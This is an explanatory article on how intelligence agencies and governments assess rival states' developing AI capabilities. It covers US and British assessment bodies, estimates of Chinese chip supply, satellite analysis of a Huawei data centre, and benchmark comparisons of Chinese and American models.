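# How Governments Assess AI Capabilities That Rivals Are Still Developing

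## What a long-range threat assessment is and who writes it

A long-range threat assessment is an official judgement of what a rival state can do now, what it may be able to do some years from now, and what it is likely to do with that ability. Governments have ordered these assessments about bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and they now want them about artificial intelligence (AI). Intelligence agencies write most of them for a small group of ministers and military chiefs, and most stay secret for decades.

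In an invented case, agencies tell their ministers that a rival has begun a large AI programme. It is buying specialised chips, building data centres in two remote provinces and hiring researchers away from its universities. The agencies think the programme could produce something of military importance in four to seven years, though it could also fail. Ministers ask what they should do this year. They could open talks with the rival, spend money on defences, or consider wrecking the programme while it is still weak. Each option has immediate drawbacks, and ministers will have to choose before the evidence is complete.

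An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which engineers feed it huge amounts of data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it does well at set tasks. The most capable models at any time are called frontier models. Training one takes a great deal of compute, or computing capacity, which means many thousands of chips in data centres that can draw as much power as a town. Running the finished model for users takes additional compute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ.

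AI is harder for an analyst to assess than a nuclear warhead plant, which has one purpose, one owner and a fixed location. Private firms build most frontier models, and the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The same model can draft a contract, write software or search an enemy's network for weak points. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said up to 2 million people a week use its GenAI.mil platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains that the platform's models come from companies such as Google and xAI. An analyst in Beijing who counted only American military laboratories would miss nearly all of this capability. Model weights are also files, so a thief or a customer can copy them to another country, which nobody can do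 with a reactor.

### Capability, intention and maturity

A threat requires both capability, which is what a state could do if it chose to, and intention, which is what its leaders want or plan to do. France has enough nuclear warheads to destroy London, but British governments do not plan against a French attack because France's leaders do not want one. A small state whose leaders hate their neighbour but which has no effective army poses little danger until it acquires one.

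Military planners often prefer to work from a rival's capabilities rather than its intentions, since a fleet takes years to build and a leader can change plans quickly. This helps less when the technology is unfinished, because analysts then have to forecast the capability as well, and the rival's leaders may not yet have decided what they want it for.

A technology is mature when it works reliably for a stated purpose, not just in a laboratory. How reliable it must be depends on that purpose. Suppose the rival's model finds a usable flaw in power-grid software in one attempt out of ten. A general who needs the lights to go out at a set hour cannot depend on it, but a spy agency that can keep trying for months may already find it good enough. Ministers therefore learn little from an estimate that the programme will "succeed" in four to seven years until somebody has defined success.

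Analysts divide what ministers want to know about a rival into secrets and mysteries. Secrets are facts that a spy, a satellite or a careful reader of procurement notices could find now, such as how many chips the rival has installed or how its latest model did in private tests. Mysteries are questions that have no answer yet. Whether today's training methods will lead to AGI depends on discoveries that nobody has made, and whether the rival's leader would use AGI to coerce a neighbour depends on a decision that the leader has not taken. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the early 1990s, helped to popularise the distinction, with the number of Soviet missiles as an example of a secret.

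Collecting more intelligence helps analysts uncover a secret, but it can mislead them about a mystery, because having a lot of information on chips and buildings makes a forecast look better founded than it is. A leader's intentions are partly a secret and partly a mystery. A stolen document may reveal what the leader plans today, but not what that leader or a successor will decide in five years.

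### Warning, and what governments do with it

Strategic warning is notice of a coming danger early enough to change policy, budgets or forces. The ministers in the invented case have four years, which is enough time for a government to train cyber defenders, replace vulnerable equipment or negotiate. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is coming within days or hours, when a government can do little more than raise the alert and use what it has. Strategic warning gives more time but is vaguer. To make it more precise, analysts choose indicators, which are observable events, picked in advance, that would make a judgement more or less likely to be right. One indicator might be a large new electricity substation beside one of those remote data centres.

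The type of warning a government has affects what kind of force it might consider. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A pre-emptive attack responds to one that the attacker believes is imminent. The textbook example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Pre-emption relies on tactical warning, such as observed movements of troops and aircraft, while prevention relies on a forecast that has to be right about both the technology and the people who will control it.

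Defensive steps can create a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to protect itself lead another to feel less safe and respond in kind. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the American research organisation RAND, gives an example in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). Some Americans have called for a crash programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Mitre grants that this makes perfect sense if the only aim is to keep the American lead, but warns that it might spur China to race. Chinese analysts would struggle to tell a protective crash programme from an aggressive one, and American analysts would then read China's response as further evidence of hostile intent. Mitre also warns that a moratorium might let China or another country pull ahead.

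### From a question to a finished paper

An assessment normally starts with a policymaker's question, and the quality of the question matters more than one might expect. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with a set of questions, reproduced in full in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He asked how well the department can predict what Chinese frontier models will do before their release, how far apart Chinese and American models are in performance and compute, and whether anyone would notice if China trained advanced systems in hidden data centres. These are mostly questions about secrets. Banks also asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that one side gains an enduring lead. That is a mystery, and an honest answer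 would set out conditions and possibilities instead of a finding.

Officials next turn the question into terms of reference, which set the period the paper will cover and define its main words. Collectors then look for evidence. They use satellite pictures, intercepted messages and human sources for a missile programme, and add scientific papers, job advertisements and public test results for AI. Banks suggested power, cooling, chip flows and facility layout as possible signs of a hidden data centre, and asked how China might disguise them.

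Secrecy does not explain every failure at this stage. Banks wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised much of the American national security community in 2025. DeepSeek had published a technical report on the model underlying its breakthrough weeks before the alarm. The surprise came at least partly from a failure to read and weigh open material.

One analyst or a small team writes the draft, which other agencies then review. In the United States, the most formal product is a National Intelligence Estimate, which presents the joint view of all the intelligence agencies. Their representatives go through the text together, often line by line, and argue over evidence and wording. This process catches errors, but it can also weaken a clear judgement until everyone finds it acceptable. To counter this, an agency that cannot accept the majority view puts its own in the text or a footnote.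 In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented from the majority, recording that it saw no compelling case that Baghdad had an integrated effort to build nuclear weapons.

The heads of the agencies then approve the paper, which uses fixed scales of wording for probability and confidence. Briefers take it to the president, senior officials and some members of Congress. By custom, it does not recommend a policy. An estimate usually takes months, a pace that suits assessments of shipbuilding better than assessments of AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that new frontier models appear many times a year. A coordinated paper can therefore be out of date by the time it is delivered.

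### Comparing both sides

An ordinary threat assessment describes the rival, while a net assessment compares both sides and estimates how they would fare against each other over time. An ordinary assessment of the invented programme might conclude that within six years the rival's models will be able to break into most of the systems that control power grids. A net assessment would also estimate how many of those systems the ministers' own utilities will have repaired by then, perhaps with AI of their own, how far the rival's grid depends on the same software, and which country would recover faster. The ministers' country may turn out to be in a worse or much better position than the rival's strength alone suggests.

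Intelligence agencies are poorly placed to compare a rival's capabilities with their own country's, because their job is to study foreigners and not their own country's forces. The Pentagon therefore set up a separate Office of Net Assessment in 1973, which Andrew Marshall ran until 2015. AI makes the comparison harder because private companies hold most of the information about the home side. A government that knows only about the models its own firms have released will get the comparison wrong, even if it has good intelligence on its rivals.

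In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the office, move its staff to other posts and draw up a plan for rebuilding it in line with the department's priorities. Interest in net assessment continued after the order. A House intelligence bill for fiscal 2026 included a section on net assessments of China, and Banks requested an estimate of Chinese AI relative to American AI, which is a net assessment even though he didn't call it one.

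### Who assesses foreign AI in Washington

The National Intelligence Council is the natural body to write a long-range American estimate on AI. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and runs the drafting and coordination of National Intelligence Estimates. Each of its officers covers a region or subject. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, dismissed the council's acting chair and deputy, weeks after the council had produced an assessment that undercut the administration's claims that the Venezuelan government controlled a criminal gang. Gabbard's office accused the two of politicising intelligence, while critics said that the dismissals themselves politicised it. In August 2025 the same office announced that it was closing the council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a public report every four years on the next two decades. Officials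 said that the group had pursued a political agenda and that its draft of the next edition broke professional standards.

Within about five months, the administration had moved against the two best-known American offices that focused mainly on the distant future. Other analysts can still write long-range papers, and there may be many classified ones on Chinese AI. But these offices had time to think about slow-moving problems because nobody expected them to brief on the morning's news, and analysts elsewhere rarely have that time.

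Congress gave part of the task to a committee. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, ordered the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The section's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), lists six duties. Four concern the Pentagon: a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists now, a forecast of the technologies that might lead to AGI, a study of how such systems would affect military operations, and a strategy for adopting them. The other two are to assess where rivals' military use of AI may go over various time horizons, including any pursuit of AGI, and to analyse the threat and develop options to counter it.

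The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and the armed services send their second-in-command officers. Of the members whom Congress named, only the under secretary for intelligence and security has intelligence as a main job. Banks proposed that the committee set requirements for the intelligence agencies and shape what they collect. That seems a realistic view of its role, and the committee seems more likely to request threat assessments than to write them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the section in one sentence, which does not mention adversaries.

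As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that it had held a first meeting. This is only weak evidence that neither happened, because the law does not require the department to announce either. The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues think it could force the Pentagon to prepare, but that busy principals might instead delegate the work to subordinates who write just enough to satisfy Congress. The unclassified part of the report must be public, so outsiders will be able to judge that part. The committee expires on 31 December 2027.

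Congress also told the committee to look for rivals' pursuit of AGI but did not define the term. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the bill had described AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* explains the law using IBM's description, which extends the requirement to any task. Without an agreed definition, two analysts with the same evidence could tell Congress opposite things. A Chinese model that outperformed specialists in programming and chemistry but failed at ordinary office work, for example, might count as AGI under a loose definition and fall far short under a strict one.

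A proposed amendment to a bill for fiscal 2027 would add people who do this work full time. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), proposed in June 2026 by Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would create a "dedicated analytical cell" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to track the progress of China and other adversaries toward AGI and advanced military AI. The cell would draw on reporting from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and write classified assessments at least once a year. It would also keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, with their key people, suppliers and estimated timelines. Its staff would have to include experts on the Chinese military, AI and intelligence analysis. To close the definitional gap, the amendment defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human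 experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence, weapons-related science and self-improvement. The department would have to define tiers of AGI to guide what the intelligence agencies collect.

A weakness of this design is that the analysts, who would know the technology well, would work for an official whose programme gains from an alarming picture of China. That official, the chief digital and AI officer, is responsible for getting the Pentagon to adopt AI. The present one, Stanley, publicly rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 as "unilateral disarmament". Harrigan's text would also have the cell recommend countermeasures and judge whether American technology controls are working, so the same people would describe the threat and propose the response. Elsewhere, the amendment would have the officer study the value of a centralised, secret AGI project under the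 department, which is close to the kind of effort that Mitre warned might start a race.

None of this is law. The House adopted Harrigan's amendment by voice vote along with dozens of others, according to the floor list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The list only briefly summarizes the amendment, as tracking Chinese AI capabilities and preparing to counter adversarial AI, and the final wording may differ from the June text. GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dates the House's passage of the whole bill to 22 July. Eight days earlier, senators had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on their own version, which was not enough to proceed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-November, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers, the House and Senate still had to negotiate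 and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* shows that members were still contesting other parts of the bill in early December. If the present Congress ends in January without a deal, the bill lapses and the cell's supporters must start again.

A smaller proposal would expand an existing document, the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list from a group that works with veterans in Congress, includes a requirement that the report assess Chinese progress toward AGI. That would make at least some of the assessment public every year.

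In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Its remit is mostly domestic. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* mentions risks to banks, energy, transport and water, with a report due in 120 days. Still, the official whose agencies assess foreign AI now also helps set American AI policy, and the custom of keeping estimates separate from policy is meant to prevent that kind of overlap.

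### Britain's two-year horizon

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of agency heads and senior officials in the Cabinet Office, approves assessments of foreign states. Its papers traditionally give one agreed view, without American-style dissenting footnotes. Officials separately rank dangers from floods to hostile attacks by likelihood and impact in the National Security Risk Assessment, so that departments know which emergencies to prepare for. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), this assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, along with any that officials rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years.

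The programme in the invented case would not appear under that rule, because it is at least four years from success. By the time it did appear, ministers would have lost most of the period in which new defences or a treaty were possible. Mengesha and colleagues add that the assessment treats AI as a chronic pressure and not as something that could cause a sudden crisis. As a warning, they point out that influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, and that plans built around it did not allow for the symptomless spread of COVID-19. Since a pandemic was already on the register, that example is better evidence against planning for one favoured scenario than against a short horizon.

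There is a reasonable case for a two-year limit, because departments use the ranking to decide what to stock and whom to train, and a likelihood figure for an AI crisis in 2033 would be close to guesswork. The limit does harm if no other document looks further ahead, but some British ones do. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* series looks about three decades ahead, and the Government Office for Science has published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible futures. Mengesha and colleagues object that the scenarios explore what might happen without working out what the government would need to be able to do in response. Neither publication estimates the progress of a particular rival's programme, and any such estimate of Chinese AI that the Joint Intelligence Committee has approved remains classified.

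## Measuring how far a rival's AI has got

A country's AI strength builds up in stages. Companies first gather the chips, electricity, money and skilled people they need, and then train models. An army or spy agency must next pick a model, connect it to its own data and teach its staff when to rely on it. Outsiders can look for evidence at every stage, but a country that leads at one stage may trail at the next.

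China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and builds data centres quickly. In Inner Mongolia, the company Envision built the first 120 megawatts of a data-centre campus in less than a year, at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. But Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that extra power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips. The newest chips from the American designer Nvidia are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's, according to an estimate in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. With the same power supply, a leading Chinese data centre would therefore do about 40% as much computing as an American one.

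China's shortage of chips is also an imperfect guide to how far its models lag. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI from public data.

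### Counting chips

To estimate a country's total AI computing power, analysts start with the chips it makes and those it imports legally, then add estimates of smuggled chips and of computing that its companies rent abroad. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak computing speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023.

A factory's output is easiest to estimate from its scarcest component. For Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, that is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. The conclusion that Huawei will be far behind can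 hold even if some of the figures are badly wrong. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still reach only about 11%.

An estimate of a rival's chip supply will be wrong if it leaves out a channel that nobody has thought of. In 2024 it emerged that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of American export restrictions. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that they were equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s, while even the highest estimates of smuggling at the time were in the tens of thousands of chips. An analyst who had counted every smuggled chip would still have missed most of the supply.

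Analysts can estimate a rival's total computing power in two different ways and compare the results. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a count of China's supply, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with an estimate of what Chinese users need. The demand estimate starts with chatbots, video generation, surveillance and other services, which would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 of them. Training adds 128,000. If only 20% of all China's AI chips are working at any given moment, as the article assumes, the total comes to 2.8 million.

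The match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the writers did not share their numbers until both had finished. The 20% comes from conversations and common opinion, and the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The same calculation gives 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The author also warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

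Even a correct count of a country's chips can overstate or understate the computing power available to its AI labs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and could simply put more of them together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that this figure includes the chips in car engines and washing machines, which are useless for training a frontier model. China's AI chips are also split among rival companies, so no single lab can use them all. A count of chips inside China also misses those that Chinese labs rent elsewhere in Asia. Washington tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

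### Sizing a data centre from orbit

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

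Cottier and Bye began by estimating the campus's cooling capacity. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof limits how much computing can go on inside. They bought high-resolution satellite pictures and recorded the type, size and number of the cooling units. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They left out the northern zone because its buildings have few cooling towers, and AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

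Next they checked whether the buildings were running. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghost images around the fans indicated that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also cites cars parked in front of one building. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August. Epoch also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported rate for the surrounding district, which lowered its estimate of the power in use to 170 MW.

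Satellite images can't show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling four months before installation. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's own disclosures imply that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The 910Cs therefore supply about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the whole site about 81,000. Colossus 2 has roughly 14 times as much computing power.

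Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger could have anywhere from about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Policymakers can rely on the finding that the Chinese site is far smaller, but the 7% figure is too uncertain to base decisions on.

Xataka reports two independent checks on Epoch's power estimate of 286 MW, a 304 MW electricity substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both are reasonably close to the estimate. The check on the chips is weaker. Cottier and Bye note that Horinger would have taken a believable 11% of all the 910Cs sold, but they get that percentage from the same sales estimates they used to estimate which chips were in the buildings.

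The comparison also covers only one site in each country, so it does not show that China as a whole has 7% as much compute as the United States. The 2025 survey of supercomputers suggested about 20%. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which suggests that China has spread its chips over many places. The pictures also do not show who uses Horinger or what for.

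Epoch was measuring a site that Huawei had already announced. Finding a hidden site, which was Senator Banks's concern, is harder. Epoch AI acknowledges that some cooling methods aren't clearly visible from outside the building, though it considers them rare. An owner who knew that analysts were counting fans could also install extra ones that cooled nothing. The method works well when owners exaggerate their capacity. In January 2026, the visible cooling at Colossus 2 could support only about 350 MW, not the claimed gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

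### Testing released models

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American officials can download a rival's product and test it on their own servers. Analysts who assessed Soviet missiles had no such access. Testers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with answers that a computer or an expert can check.

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Between May and July 2026 it published evaluations of three leading Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

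| Benchmark and task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turn known browser flaws into working attacks | n/a | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: solve hacking puzzles | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fix reported faults in real software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
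| GPQA-Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: solve school competition mathematics | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models almost tie on mathematics and science, where every model scores close to the maximum and the tests can no longer separate them. They fall far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, so developers cannot train on its questions. Questions from a public benchmark can leak into the training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model then scores better than it would on new problems of the same kind.

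Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) used a wider set of tests, fixed before it saw any results, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

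CAISI's results need some caution too. Small details of the set-up can change scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a special prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China. It guarded against unfairness by using developers' recommended settings and reproducing some of their published scores. Its unpublished tests are the best protection against leaked questions, but no Chinese lab can rerun them to check the results.

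The latest of the three evaluations, which CAISI ran with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same test two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points mean little. The most serious outcome on the test is taking over the target so that it runs the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 managed this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20. The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

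### How a lead in months is calculated

CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro makes a good worked example. It adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, counting each of five subject areas equally. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

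CAISI converted the gap in points into months by finding when the best American models were at about DeepSeek's level. GPT-5 had reached that level about eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same approach puts GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about six months behind overall, because it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of only four months, and a single figure for "Chinese AI" averages over such differences.

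Another problem is that scores jump from one release to the next, so the measured gap depends on which models are compared. Suppose a Chinese model scores 105 in June, and the leading American models scored 100 the previous October and 110 in February. The Chinese lab is eight months behind if its model is matched to the weaker American model and four months behind if it is matched to the stronger. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's releases and measure the gap between the lines. That gives six months here, but it assumes steady progress between releases, which nobody observed.

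The estimated gap between AI models depends heavily on the method used. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a rise of 8 points takes almost seven months. Both calculations are sound, but the first measures how recently closed models were at the same level, while the second assumes that closed models kept improving at their long-run pace, when they had probably sped up.

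Rankings and percentages are even less stable. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 entered the testing company Artificial Analysis's index in third place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. An assessment based on this ranking would have put China almost level with the United States in July but further behind in September.

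In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at only 3%, the smallest yet. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. China Daily, a state newspaper, repeated the figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Late in November Tom's Hardware reported a gap of 28% on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. New American releases explain part of the change, and Artificial Analysis had also revised its index in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores by some points. The main reason, though, is that a percentage of a benchmark score has no fixed meaning, since gaining the last few points may take no skill on an easy test but a year of work on a hard one.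 A fair reading of the published estimates is that Chinese models were six to nine months behind in overall capability in late 2026, with wider differences by subject.

### What the scores leave out

All these estimates compare models tested by someone outside the developer. Labs finish models before releasing them, and may never release some. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A Chinese analyst who could test only public American models that summer would have found GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench and missed Mythos Preview at 57%. American analysts likewise can't test any models that Chinese labs are holding back. If American labs wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing, the true gap is larger than the gap between public models. A state that wanted to hide its progress could also make itself look further behind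 than it is.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, also makes scores harder to interpret. Three American agencies publicly accused Chinese developers of doing this. Two months later, in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Several leading Chinese labs dispute this. A distilled model may do very well on the kinds of question its developer copied and poorly on others, so a test of the copied subjects can overstate its general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking. But its developer, Moonshot, could also have put less effort into hacking, and GLM-5.2 lags less in hacking than it does overall.

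Distillation matters more for forecasts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. It compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Besides distillation, they benefit from published ideas, stolen secrets, smuggled chips and training methods that American firms have already paid to test. Such a follower can close in quickly without being able to overtake, because it has less to copy as it gets nearer. Straight-line forecasts of when China will draw level don't account for this slowdown.

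Following a leading lab also makes compute a weaker guide to capability, since a lab that knows which methods work wastes less compute on those that don't. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If the multiple were four, a fourteenfold advantage in hardware would be worth only about two steps. CAISI found signs of Chinese efficiency when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. But CAISI used the developers' list prices, and Chinese labs are in a price war, so some of the savings may come from discounting rather than efficiency.

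### Papers, people and purchases

Research papers can reveal a lab's methods, the number of chips it used and sometimes the cost of its training, but readers often misinterpret the figures. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, yet many commentators treated this as the cost of the whole project. Counting papers is even less reliable, because it favours labs that publish a lot, and a lab may stop publishing just when its work becomes important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and guessed correctly that the Americans were building a bomb.

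Hiring shows where a lab expects to grow and whether talent is moving between countries. Famous returnees are a poor sample for judging that movement. Some well-known Chinese researchers, including the head of Moonshot, have gone home from the United States, but Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at such institutions in 2025. Headcount is also a poor measure of a lab's ability. DeepSeek startled Washington in January 2025, yet an analyst who ranked labs by size would have ignored it, because even at the end of that year it had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

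The best public evidence of military use comes from procurement notices. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many unclassified purchases online, and the notices can identify the buyer and what it wants. They show demand, but they don't prove that a supplier delivered anything or that soldiers use it, and they leave out secret purchases. Open-weight models add a new gap, because a unit can download one for free and only has to buy computers to run it. The House committee's report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, as well as a classified annex, so its readers in Congress have evidence that the public cannot check.

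The limited evidence suggests that military use lags well behind what the models can do. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in 2026 that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The Chinese editors presented the report as an example of how American hawks think and warned readers that it did not represent objective fact. Their suspicion is understandable, but hawks have less reason to exaggerate a Chinese weakness than a Chinese strength.

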